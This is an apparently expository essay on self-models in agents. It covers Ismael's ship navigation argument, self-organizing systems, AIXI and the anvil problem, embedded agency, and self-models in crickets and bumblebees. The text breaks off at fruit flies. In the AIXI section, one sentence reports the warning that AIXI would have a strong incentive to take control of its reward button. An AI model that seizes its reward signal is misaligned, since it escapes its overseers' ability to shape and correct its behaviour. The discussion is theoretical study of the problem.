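Ismael bases her case for self-governance on the example of a ship that locates itself on a map and uses the map to steer. By "the ship" she means the crew, the instruments and the computers as well as the vessel. The navigators need to know where the ship is before they can compare their options, whereas a chess program can compare moves without representing much about itself. Ismael contrasts the ship with ant colonies and other systems that produce order without any such map.

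### How the ship steers

An earlier paper, Ismael's *Saving the Baby* (2006), describes the cycle in more detail:

1. Crew members sight landmarks and read instruments.
2. Others turn the readings into coordinates and mark the ship's position on the map, along with the direction it is pointing.
3. An officer, a team or a computer compares that position with the destination, plots alternative routes and picks one.
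4. Commands go out to the crew, who carry them out without needing to understand the plan.
5. The ship moves, so the crew's next sightings are different, and the mark on the map moves too.

Ismael calls the steps done on the map, from locating the ship to choosing a course, the self-representational loop. It is a loop because the new sightings depend partly on what the ship has just done.

A map, in her sense, represents the landscape independently of where the ship is. A reef stays at the same place on the chart wherever the ship goes, and only the mark for the ship moves. In the terms used for the other cases, the chart is a world model and the mark is a small self-model. Because they are separate, a chart drawn years ago by strangers can guide the ship once someone plots the ship's position.

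Nobody on the ship needs to understand the whole operation. Ismael supposes that each crew member follows a simple script, such as reading a dial and passing on the number. She compares them to cellular automata because each responds only to their immediate surroundings, like a cell in Rule 110. Even the officers don't have all the information, which comes together only on the map.

Seifert and Hutchins's *Learning from Error* describes navigation teams they watched at work on large naval ships. A sailor who sights a landmark may treat its bearing, or compass direction, as just three digits to read off a scale. The plotter turns the digits back into a direction and draws a line on the chart. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always uses three, which form a small triangle where they cross. A mistake in any one of them makes the triangle bigger, so the plotter can see that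 something is wrong.

The teams made surprisingly many errors and caught nearly all of them. Seifert and Hutchins think it helped that sailors take sightings before they move on to plotting, so the people who receive the numbers have usually done the job of the people who send them. Their understanding makes the ship safer, but Ismael's argument only requires that a ship could steer by a map without that understanding, as a computer-controlled ship can.

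### Order without a map

An ant colony can find spilled sugar and carry it home, though no ant knows where the sugar is in relation to the nest. Ants that find it leave a chemical trail, which other ants follow and reinforce. Ismael points out that a person watching from above can see where the trail leads and clean up the sugar, using information that isn't available to any single ant.

A slime mould spends most of its life as separate cells. When food runs short, the cells release the chemical cAMP, and any cell it reaches releases more. The concentrations form a spiral, and each cell moves towards the highest concentration it can detect. The cells gather at the centre of the spiral and build a stalk with a cap that spreads spores.

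If a hydra, a small freshwater animal, is cut in two, the upper half grows a new tail and the lower half grows a new head. The concentrations of certain chemicals vary through the body, and the concentration at each point switches genes on or off in the cells there, so nothing in either half has to know which end is missing.

The physicist Hermann Haken describes such cases using order parameters, a few quantities that summarize the collective state of a system and also control its parts. In a laser, the order parameter is the light wave, which the atoms produce together and which then synchronizes their emission. Haken calls this circular causality. In the slime mould, the pattern of cAMP plays the same role.

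Ismael concedes that someone could call such a field a distributed self-model, because its value at each point carries information about the whole and affects the parts nearby. The cAMP field is a better candidate than a hurricane's pressure field because it can mislead the cells that follow it. Biologists can draw slime-mould cells to the tip of a fine glass tube that leaks cAMP, even if no other cells have gathered there.

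But the slime mould doesn't reason with this field. Each cell responds to the concentration around it, and nothing collects the concentrations from different places, compares them with earlier ones on record, or works out what would happen if the cells gathered somewhere else. A higher concentration also always attracts a cell.

Army ants that lose the main trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die of exhaustion. Each ant is responding to the trail as it normally would. A navigator plotting their positions would notice after one lap that they were back where they started, but the ants have no such plot.

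### Same bearing, different commands

Ismael makes the contrast precise using response functions. A response function is the mapping from what reaches a system to what it does:

response = f(stimulus)

In a self-organizing system, f stays much the same, apart from changes such as wear or growth. In a system that learns by conditioning, f changes slowly, over many repetitions. In a self-governing system, f changes as soon as the system's information about its own position changes.

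Suppose a ship is heading due north and its crew sights a lighthouse straight ahead. The ship must be somewhere on the line that runs south from the lighthouse, but the bearing doesn't show how far south. The navigators work that out from their last plotted position and the distance the ship has sailed since. They are heading for a harbour 3 miles east and 1 mile south of the lighthouse. There is also an anchorage 4 miles west and 4 miles south of the lighthouse.

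| Bearing of lighthouse | Plotted position | Destination | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due north | 4 miles south of lighthouse | Harbour | Turn right 45° |
| Due north | 1 mile south of lighthouse | Harbour | Turn right 90° |
| Due north | 4 miles south of lighthouse | Anchorage | Turn left 90° |

The stimulus is the same in every row. The command also depends on the plotted position p and the goal g, so we can write it as f(stimulus; p, g). Each combination of p and g gives the ship a different response function.

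Now suppose the ship is 4 miles south of the lighthouse, but the navigators have plotted it only 1 mile south. They turn east towards the harbour. After 3 miles they expect to have arrived, with the lighthouse at 288° on the compass. Instead, the ship is 3 miles south of the harbour and the lighthouse is at 323°. The unexpected bearing lets the navigators correct the plot. The mistake in the plot was enough to change the ship's course, so the ship uses its self-model.

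A small boat could instead have a light sensor on each side of its bow and a rudder that turns it towards the brighter side. In all three rows of the table, this boat would go straight on until it hit the rocks under the lighthouse. It takes different paths from different starting points, but only because the light reaches it from different directions. Ismael points out that behaviour varies with location whenever the stimulus does, but that it is much harder to make the response function (how a system responds to a given stimulus) vary with location, as the ship's does.

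Conditioning could improve the boat. Suppose that every time it hit the rocks, a mechanism shifted its aim slightly to the right of the light. After dozens of trips from the same starting point, the boat might reach the harbour. If its owner then wanted it to go to the anchorage, it would need dozens more. Conditioning works well when circumstances change slowly compared with the time it takes to learn. A ship's position changes constantly, so the ship needs a record of it that can change just as fast.

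### Is a changing response function enough?

Any device with a memory can respond differently to the same input. Pressing a lamp's button turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, so the lamp's response function changes with every press. Ismael can exclude the lamp because she requires the changes to track the system's external circumstances.

*E. coli* is harder to exclude. The same concentration of food can make it more or less likely to tumble, depending on chemical tags that record the past few seconds. Its response function therefore changes about as quickly as its surroundings do when it swims. Ismael could answer that the bacterium has no map, because the tags affect its motors in a fixed way and it can't combine them with a stored landmark or a new destination. That is a good answer, but it implies that a system is self-governing because it has a map and compares routes.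 A rapidly changing response function is only a sign of those abilities, since other mechanisms can produce it too.

Ismael also suggests that a self-governing system's behavior can be more complex than its input. A person's reaction to a piece of news, for example, depends on many things that the news doesn't contain. She contrasts this with the economist Herbert Simon's observation that an ant's winding path owes its complexity to the ground it crosses. Some ants do more than this. A desert ant keeps track of the distance and direction it has walked, and can head straight home after a winding search for food.

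She admits that this isn't a clean test. It applies only to deterministic systems, since a machine that acted at random could also produce behaviour more complex than its input. There is also no agreed way to measure the input's complexity, because that depends on which differences in the input count for the system.

Predictability doesn't help much either in telling which systems govern themselves. Ismael argues that ant colonies and traffic, once settled, behave in much the same way whenever outside conditions are the same, whereas self-governing systems are less regular. But a ferry that steers by a map is much easier to predict than a hurricane, because its captain uses her knowledge of the ship's position to keep to the timetable despite wind and tide.

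Ismael describes another difference that provides a more promising test. A self-governing system has a single place where an outsider can influence the whole. A legislature can stop a chain of shops from selling bullets by giving an order to the head office, without going to each shop. Anyone who wants to redirect an ant colony has to change the trails that the ants will encounter.

To tell whether a system uses a self-model, we need to change the model and check whether the system's behavior changes to match. If someone moves the mark for the ship's position 2 miles east on its map, the ship should take the course that would suit a ship 2 miles further east. Finding a single control that affects the whole system isn't enough. Turning down the power to a laser affects all its atoms at once, but it doesn't make them behave as if they were somewhere else.

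### Does the map have to be in one place?

Dennett argues that the brain is like a termite colony. When scientists look inside, they find many processes working in parallel and no central office, so he concludes that the self in charge is a useful fiction. Ismael accepts that there is no central office, but thinks a system can have a map without one. The ship's map could be spread through a computer's memory, and the screen that displays it is only for people to look at. The map must bring together information from different sources, and the machinery that steers the ship must use it.

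This reply makes a distributed map harder to distinguish from the slime mould's distributed field, but the two still differ. On the ship, the crew's readings affect the course only after the navigators have combined them with one another and with the chart, so a reading from a second landmark can show that the first was wrong before anyone touches the rudder. In the slime mould, by contrast, the concentration around a cell moves that cell directly.

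Ismael also describes a ship that has a map but doesn't steer by it. The navigators plot the ship's position and choose courses, but nobody passes their decisions to the helm, so moving the mark on the map would change their notes but not the ship's course. She thinks that Dennett, in some of his writing, treats the stories people tell about themselves like this map, as a by-product of processes that control behaviour without them. She doubts that evolution would have produced equipment that uses so many resources if it did nothing. Her argument makes Dennett's picture less likely but doesn't refute it, since the stories might help people influence others.

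The philosopher Alicia Juarrero (2000) challenges the contrast between top-down control and self-organization. In *Dynamics in Action*, she argues that an intention works as an order parameter, like the light wave in a laser. The intention arises by self-organization and then guides a person's movements throughout an action by making some more likely than others. If she is right, top-down control can itself be a product of self-organization.

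But the light wave in a laser guides the atoms without representing anything. Juarrero adds that an action must carry out the meaningful content of the intention behind it, so she too needs more than an order parameter like that wave. Her view and Ismael's may be compatible, because a pattern could arise by self-organization and still work as a map, as long as it represented the system's position and the process that chose between actions used it.

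Even steering by a map may depend on self-organization. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a navigation team that lost an important piece of equipment while its ship was entering a harbour. After some chaos, the team settled into a new way of working. Some of it was deliberate, but the new division of mental work arose as individuals adapted to the demands in front of them. The team was using the solution before any member could have described it.

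Ismael expects some systems to combine self-governance with self-organization. The human heart beats without deliberation, and running every decision through a self-model would take a lot of time and resources. She recommends self-organization as the default explanation for behaviour in nature that merely looks purposeful. She leaves open whether self-governing systems are a special kind of self-organizing system or a separate category.

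A system can use a self-model without being centralized. Suppose a ship's engineers estimate the remaining fuel and use the estimate to compare speeds, while the officers on the bridge plot the ship's position and compare courses. Each group uses a model of the ship. But if they don't share their information, the ship may set out for a port 300 miles away with enough fuel for 200. Choosing a nearer port requires a process that uses both the fuel estimate and the position. That process could be spread over several people or machines, as long as it combines their information.

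### Does a guided missile have a self?

Ismael lists missiles that navigate by GPS among her examples of self-governing systems. Such a missile has an estimate of its own position. False satellite signals can make the estimate wrong, accurate ones can correct it, and the guidance system uses it to steer. The answer to the first four of the five questions is therefore yes. The answer to the fifth depends on the design. It is yes if the missile works out how much fuel it would use on each of several routes and picks the best, because it then represents what would happen to it on each route. It is no if the missile only steers along the line from its estimated position to its target, since it makes no such comparison.

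This still doesn't make the missile a self in any rich sense. Ismael describes self-governance as a foundation on which a self can develop, and places "the first glimmer of selfhood" at the point when an agent models its situation in objective terms. Human beings add a remembered past, language and a social life.

In her later work *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) adds that a self-governing system must weigh competing demands and decide what would be best for the system as a whole, as a person might weigh hunger against the need to finish some work. Human beings and some groups also have what she calls a voice: they explicitly ascribe judgements to themselves. For example, a jury delivers a verdict that belongs to the jury and not to any one juror.

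She also explains what the "I" requires in different kinds of statement. The "I" of "I see" requires a point of view that combines several senses. The "I" of "I think" requires a system that ascribes beliefs to itself and checks whether they are consistent, and the "I" of "I do" requires this reflective point of view to guide action. A missile that combines satellite signals with readings from other sensors has at most the beginnings of the "I" of "I see". It probably isn't self-governing by the 2014 definition, because its guidance system doesn't take into account what would be good for the missile.

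None of this settles whether a self-governing system has experience. In a review of Ismael's later book *How Physics Makes Us Free* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Carl Hoefer points out that her favourite comparison for the self is a corporation, which isn't conscious.

A missile's model of itself can also leave out something very important. The missile can estimate its position accurately all the way to the target without representing that reaching the target will destroy it.

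## AIXI, a planner with no model of itself

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about an unknown world and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It plans much better than the missile, and its model of the world is in one sense the best possible. But like the missile, it has no model of itself.

### The decision rule

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, and its environment sends back an observation o, such as a camera image, and a reward r, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in cycle k, when the last cycle is m:

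a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- U is a universal computer, and each q is a program for it. A program stands for one way the environment might work. It takes AIXI's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output.
- The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything AIXI has seen so far.
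- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so simpler environments count for more. A program that is three bits longer gets one eighth of the weight.
- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the last cycle.
- Each Σ before the brackets averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the action with the highest average. "Arg max" means the action itself rather than its score.

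This makes AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly. In *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) proved that finite computation can't even approximate AIXI, but can approximate agents that do almost as well.

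The rule refers to AIXI's own future, because each later max is a choice that AIXI has yet to make. To predict those choices, AIXI works out the best action for every situation and assumes that it will take that action. It doesn't use any description of itself to make these predictions, and no observation can revise the assumption.

*Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) claims that to predict how events will play out, we need a model of ourselves that predicts what we would do in given circumstances. AIXI is a counterexample, since it calculates its future choices directly. The claim is more plausible for people, who can't do that calculation.

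Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can affect his brain. They call agents like Alexei "dualistic". They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it.

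The programs AIXI uses to model its environment all take its actions as outside input, as a video game does from a controller. None of these programs could contain AIXI, because they are computable and AIXI isn't. In 2012, Hutter asked whether AIXI has and uses a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm, and left the question open.

A robot that ran an approximation of AIXI might still learn the length of its arm, since the arm is part of the environment that the programs describe. It would then have a model of its body but not of the process choosing its movements, even if it could see the computer running that process.

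### The anvil problem

According to *Anvil Problem*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and a computable version of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

Suppose a robot has ten cycles left, earns a reward of 1 in each, and could drop an anvil on a nearby metal box. It considers two programs that both fit everything it has seen. In program A, dropping the anvil doesn't change the reward. In program B, which is three bits longer, breaking the box doubles the reward.

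| | Weight | Reward if it leaves the anvil | Reward if it drops the anvil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 8/9 | 10 | 10 |
| Program B | 1/9 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | | 10 | 11.1 |

The robot drops the anvil. But the box holds the robot's computer, so it never chooses anything again and earns nothing.

More computing power wouldn't prevent this mistake. The programs describe what the world sends back, but AIXI chooses its actions in the max terms, which are outside every program. So no program can represent the anvil ending AIXI's ability to choose.

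### Treating the end of reward as an outcome

AIXI can, however, represent something with the same effect. In a program C, dropping the anvil could lead to zero reward forever. A program could also stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death the second way, as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. If some programs might stop, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying. They prove that AIXI treats such a stop exactly like a state with zero reward forever.

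If C has probability c, the average reward for dropping the anvil falls to 11.1 × (1 − c). The robot leaves the anvil alone only if c is more than 10 per cent. AIXI could therefore avoid dropping the anvil, but it would need a reason to give C that much probability. If A, B and C make the same predictions about everything before the drop, the robot can't use its experience to choose between them, and their relative probabilities depend only on their lengths.

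Death has a value of zero because there are no more rewards to add up, not because the agent has assessed what being destroyed would mean for it. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows how its environment works will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative, but seek it if they are always negative. For example, if every cycle brought −1 instead of 1, ten more cycles would total −10, so the agent would prefer death, which is worth zero.

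AIXI also grows more confident that its environment is safe the longer it survives, even if the environment is dangerous. Suppose it starts out considering two environments equally likely: a safe one, and one that has a 10 per cent chance of killing it in each cycle. The chance of surviving 20 cycles in the dangerous one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so if AIXI survives that long, it favours the safe one by about 8 to 1. Only its own death would be evidence for the dangerous one, and it can't learn from that.

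Martin and colleagues add that an AIXI that always avoids a cliff may keep believing that jumping would kill it. More generally, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't.

People can't learn from their own deaths either, but they can learn from other people's, because they know other people are built much as they are. If AIXI watched an anvil crush a robot identical to its own, its observations would continue, and it would have no built-in reason to think the same thing could happen to it.

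### Learning from partial damage

A stronger reply is that AIXI could learn from damage it survives. Engineers might briefly cover the robot's camera or unplug its arm. A simple program that accounted for these events might also predict that heavier damage would cut off observations permanently, which would raise the probability of C.

*The Problem with AIXI* argues that this kind of learning is too limited. AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips and still confidently predict that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories, because its decision rule takes the record of past actions and observations as given.

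Suppose engineers put an electrode in the robot's computer that makes the robot move right when the calculation picks left. If the record then lists "right", AIXI learns nothing about the electrode, because its rule treats the move as an ordinary past action, as if a friend had briefly held Alexei's controller and pressed the wrong button.

A modified AIXI could recalculate what it would have chosen and compare that with the movement its camera shows. After enough mismatches, it could learn that electrodes can disrupt the link between its choices and its movements, and infer that an anvil would do so permanently. This would be a small self-model, limited to that link. The agent still couldn't represent a fault in the calculation itself, because it relies on that calculation to detect mismatches.

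Hutter has also suggested that a person could watch AIXI and adjust its rewards, lowering them as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. That might well teach AIXI to leave anvils alone, but not why it should, so it might need separate training to avoid a deep pond. Demski and Garrabrant warn that AIXI would have a strong incentive to take control of the reward button.

These replies show that AIXI wouldn't necessarily destroy itself. With careful teaching, it might protect its computer quite reliably, but it would treat the computer as an object whose damage tends to precede low rewards.

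### Why a self-model must leave things out

Giving the agent a complete model of the world, including itself, can't solve this problem, because an agent inside the world is smaller than the world. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent can't fit inside its own head, since a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

A machine with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If 6 of those bits hold its self-model, the model can distinguish only 64 states, so each of its settings must cover 16 states of the machine on average. If all 10 bits held the self-model, the model would be the machine's entire memory, with no memory left for using it.

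The machine's program is easier to represent than its changing state, because a program can contain a full description of its own code. But even with that description, the program may have to run a copy of itself to find out what it will do, and that copy would run another, and so on without end.

Some self-predictions would fail even with unlimited memory and time. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still being built, while the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Similarly, if an agent always did the opposite of what its self-model predicted, the prediction would always be wrong.

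These are parts of what Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of embedded agency, which is how to explain good reasoning by an agent that is part of its own environment. They divide it into four overlapping problems:

- **Decision theory:** how an agent can compare actions when its own choice is one more fact about the world.
- **Embedded world models:** how to model a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it.
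- **Robust delegation:** how an agent can trust its successors, including its own future self, when they may be more capable than it is.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to keep the agent's parts from working against one another.

The first of these problems shows that an agent can know too much about itself. Suppose that it can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. One standard way to evaluate taking the $10 is to calculate

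P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10)

If the agent is already certain that it will take the $5, this is 0/0, and it can't evaluate the alternative.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, looks for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this earns more. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent didn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" claim counts as true when its first half is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

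To compare options, an agent has to treat its choice as open, even though a perfect self-model would already contain that choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's more ordinary example of useful ignorance, someone driving to a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts her future self to handle the rest.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, adds a model of the agent's own behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as uncertain of its own strategy. For each action it could take now, Self-AIXI uses a self-model to predict what it would do afterwards and a world model to predict the rewards, instead of planning every future choice.

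Suppose a robot can take a long road worth 6 or a short road over a weak bridge. The short road is worth 10 if the robot crosses the bridge slowly and 0 if it rushes. AIXI values the short road at 10 because it assumes it will cross slowly. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives a 50 per cent chance of rushing, the short road is worth only 5, so Self-AIXI takes the long road. If that chance is 20 per cent instead, the short road is worth 8 and Self-AIXI takes it. Self-AIXI therefore uses its self-model to decide, since changing only the self-model's prediction changes which road it takes.

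The self-model can also be wrong. If the robot did reach the bridge, it would compare crossing slowly with rushing and choose to cross slowly. It could then use the record of its own actions to correct the self-model, but a robot that always took the long road would never discover the error.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that people plan similarly, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following. But predicting your own behaviour is different from understanding what produces it. If every strategy Self-AIXI considers always specifies a next action, its self-model will predict actions even after the anvil lands, so Self-AIXI is no safer than AIXI.

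### Do capable agents need a self-model?

Engineers give AIXI-like planners a world model, but many AI systems learn to act without being given one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models.

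The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and we want to find this figure by giving a robot goals. With its first move, the robot must commit to one of two ways to succeed: the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, or it opens more than k times. With k = 6, "at most 6" has a 35 per cent chance, so a capable robot picks "more than 6". With k = 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so it switches. From the switch at k = 7, we can infer that the robot's choices reflect a probability of about 0.7.

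In general, if p is the true probability, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If p = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also show that the argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate results, since nobody can recover a model from their choices.

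*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. It also shows that the agent needs to achieve far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

This result is much more substantial than the good regulator theorem because it recovers actual probabilities. But it shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour, not that any separate part of the agent holds the model or that the agent consults it.

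The proof doesn't extend to self-models in general. The model it recovers describes how the environment responds to actions. The proof treats the agent as a rule that turns histories and goals into actions, so the model doesn't include how the agent makes its choices. The proof also assumes that every state of the environment can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover the anvil case, where a crushed computer can't repair itself.

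It may cover some facts about the agent's body, if we count those as part of the environment. By this theorem, a robot that can reliably reach any battery level we ask for must behave as if it knows how its actions use up and restore charge. But the theorem can't include an empty battery unless someone else recharges the robot, because the robot couldn't leave that state on its own.

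## Bumblebees and robots that take their own bodies into account

An animal needs information about its own body even when it isn't planning anything, because its own movements cause much of what it senses. When you turn your head, the image on each retina slides sideways, much as it would if the room were spinning. An animal that couldn't tell the two apart would repeatedly be startled by its own movements.

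### Crickets that discount their own song

A male cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together, and his ears are on his front legs. The song is over 100 decibels at its source, according to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, so every chirp strongly stimulates his own ears. Even so, he can respond to other sounds while he sings.

James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig worked out how in the early 2000s. Crickets rarely sing with electrodes in them, so Hedwig had first found a way to trigger the song by injecting a drug into the brain. The two then recorded from neurons in the hearing pathway and found that these responded less to sound during each chirp than between chirps. The noise of the song wasn't the cause, because the same thing happened in crickets that were missing a forewing and made the singing movements silently. In 2006 Poulet and Hedwig traced the effect to a single neuron that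 fires in time with the song and inhibits the hearing pathway. Biologists call this kind of signal a corollary discharge, a copy of a motor command that lets an animal discount the effects of its own movement.

Crickets do something similar with wind. Organs at the rear of the body detect the air that an approaching predator pushes ahead of it and trigger an escape. A singing cricket's wings stir the air too. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, studied crickets whose nervous systems were producing the commands for the song while their wings stayed still. Neurons in the escape pathway fired less in response to a puff of air when it coincided with those commands. Since the wings were still, the inhibition must have come from the commands themselves.

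The signal has some features of a self-model. It carries information about what the cricket is doing, and it can mislead the rest of the nervous system. When a cricket was sitting quietly and Poulet and Hedwig stimulated the neuron that carries the signal, its hearing pathway responded less to outside sounds, just as if it were singing. But the signal contains no estimate of how loud the song is or whether the wings moved, and there is no sign that the cricket uses it to compare actions. "Cancellation signal" seems a better description, because the signal dampens the cricket's hearing at each chirp.

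Some electric fish have a more sophisticated version. They sense their surroundings with pulses of electricity, and each pulse also stimulates their own sense organs. In 1981 Curtis Bell reported an experiment on paralysed fish, which kept sending the command for a pulse without producing one. He paired each command with an artificial stimulus for several minutes, then removed the stimulus. Cells in the brain now responded to the command alone, in roughly the opposite way to how they had responded to the stimulus. They had learned to predict what usually followed the command and subtract it. This prediction can be wrong about the fish's effect on its own senses, and experience corrects it, so it is closer to a self-model than the cricket's signal. But it covers only what the fish is about to sense from a pulse it has already decided to send.

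### Bumblebees at a gap

Flying through a gap depends on the animal's width, a more lasting fact. Bumblebees are useful for studying this because workers from the same colony vary widely in size, and damage to their wings never heals. In *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020) tested whether bees of different sizes treat the same gap differently.

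Their bees flew through a tunnel about 1.5 metres long between the hive and a feeding chamber. Once the bees were used to the tunnel, the experimenters put a thin wall across it, with a gap in the upper half. The gap was 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50 or 60 millimetres wide, in random order. They let in one returning bee at a time, filmed it from above, and removed the wall after each flight so that the bees had little chance to practise. They analysed 400 flights by bees with wingspans of 18 to 33 millimetres.

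Every bee got through, even when the gap was narrower than its wingspan. Each bee first flew from side to side, facing the gap. If the gap was narrow, the bee then turned and flew through partly or completely sideways. A bumblebee's wingspan is nearly twice its length, so a bee that measures 27 millimetres across its wings takes up only about 14 millimetres when it flies sideways.

How far a bee turned depended on the width of the gap divided by its own wingspan. A gap of 40 millimetres is 2 wingspans wide for a bee of 20 millimetres, but only 1.25 wingspans wide for a bee of 32. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, reports that bees start to turn at a ratio of about 2, so the smaller bee would fly more or less straight through this gap and the larger one would turn. The time they spent scanning also followed the ratio:

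time in seconds = 2.344 × (gap/wingspan)^(−1.842)

This gives about 0.65 seconds for a gap of two wingspans and 2.3 seconds for a gap of one.

Turning sideways didn't always protect the bees. At gaps equal to their wingspan, their wings still hit the edges in about 40 per cent of flights. People turn in much the same way at doorways. Warren, who also worked on the bee experiment, had found with Suzanne Whang that adults of different sizes all begin to turn their shoulders when an opening is about 1.3 times as wide as they are.

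### A stored size or a learned habit

To judge a gap, a bee has to get around the fact that a narrow gap nearby can look the same as a wide one farther away. Scanning can solve this, because near edges slide across the eye faster than distant ones. Suppose that a bee flies sideways at speed V and sees an edge at an angle θ from straight ahead, and that this angle changes at a rate ω. Then

sideways distance to the edge = V sin θ cos θ / ω

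If the bee flies at 100 millimetres a second, and each edge is at 45° and moves across its view at 2.5 radians a second, each edge is 100 × 0.5/2.5 = 20 millimetres to the side, so the gap is 40 millimetres wide.

The bee can't see its own speed directly, but Warren points out that it could work out its speed from how far it leans. Hairs on its neck probably register the tilt. A hovering body that tilts by a small angle ρ accelerates sideways at gρ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a lean of 0.1 radians, or about 6°, brings the bee to roughly 100 millimetres a second in a tenth of a second.

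If the bee's nervous system effectively measures this speed in wingspans per second, the calculated width of the gap is also in wingspans. For a bee with a wingspan of 20 millimetres, 100 millimetres a second is 5 wingspans a second, so the same calculation gives a gap of 2 wingspans. For a bee with a wingspan of 32 millimetres, it gives a gap of 1.25 wingspans. On this account, each bee needs only one setting that reflects its size, and Warren thinks bees acquire it by flying through gaps and sometimes touching the edges.

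Warren doesn't think the setting is a representation. He follows the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, such as walk on a surface or pass through a gap. Warren thinks the bee's visual system only has to be tuned to its circumstances, just as a fish can swim without knowing the laws of hydrodynamics.

One of his experiments with Whang shows how little an animal might have to store. People looked at openings and judged whether they could walk straight through. When the experimenters secretly raised the floor that people saw, narrower openings began to look passable. We would expect this if people compare the opening's width with the height of their eyes above the floor, since the raised floor made that height seem smaller. Wherever the floor was, their judgements changed when the opening's width was about 0.29 times their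 apparent eye height. Someone could use this ratio without storing the width of their shoulders.

But the ratio works only because shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height. If someone puts on a bulky backpack, the old ratio underestimates the gap they need until experience corrects it. A bee's setting could be wrong in the same way. The setting can be called "tuning" and still meet some of the conditions for a very small self-model.

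The bee might manage with even less. It could turn a little more at a certain kind of gap after each collision, and a little less after each easy passage. Large bees would hit the edges of a 40-millimetre gap more often than small bees, so each bee would learn to turn at gaps too narrow for it. Its behaviour would then match its size even though nothing in it represented that size. Adult bees don't grow, so the habit would rarely need to change.

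Ravi and colleagues doubt that trial and error could fully explain the bees' behaviour at gaps. A bee would have to learn both when and how far to turn, and every mistake would risk damaging its wings. Giurfa and Luyat (2021), in *Gap affordance judgments in bumblebees*, are less worried about this risk, since bees get plenty of practice on foraging trips and bumping into grass and leaves does little damage. Bees also learn readily from other cues. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues* describes earlier work in which they learned to use colours to decide which way to steer through a tunnel. The bees at the gaps were experienced foragers, and Ravi and colleagues accept that earlier learning probably played some part.

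Giurfa and Luyat also suggest that what a bee sees may already be scaled to its body, because small bees fly faster than large ones. By the formula above, however, this difference would have the opposite effect. If every bee assumed the same speed, the edges would move past a small bee more quickly, and it would judge the gap to be narrower than a large bee would.

The experiment shows that something in each bee is fitted to its size, but either a stored measure or a set of habits could produce these results. Ravi and colleagues say that their findings don't necessarily mean that bees have an internal model of their bodies or any awareness of their size. A better test would use several tasks. If a bee's effective width changed and it learned this at one kind of obstacle, a single stored measure would help it immediately at a different kind, while separate habits would have to change one at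 a time.

### Fruit flies with the wrong idea of their size

Experiments on fruit flies have come closer to changing an insect's estimate of its own size. When a fly walks up to a gap wider than its stride, it either reaches with its forelegs and tries to climb across, or turns away. Adult flies differ in size by about 15 per cent, depending on conditions such as their diet as larvae, but an adult never grows.

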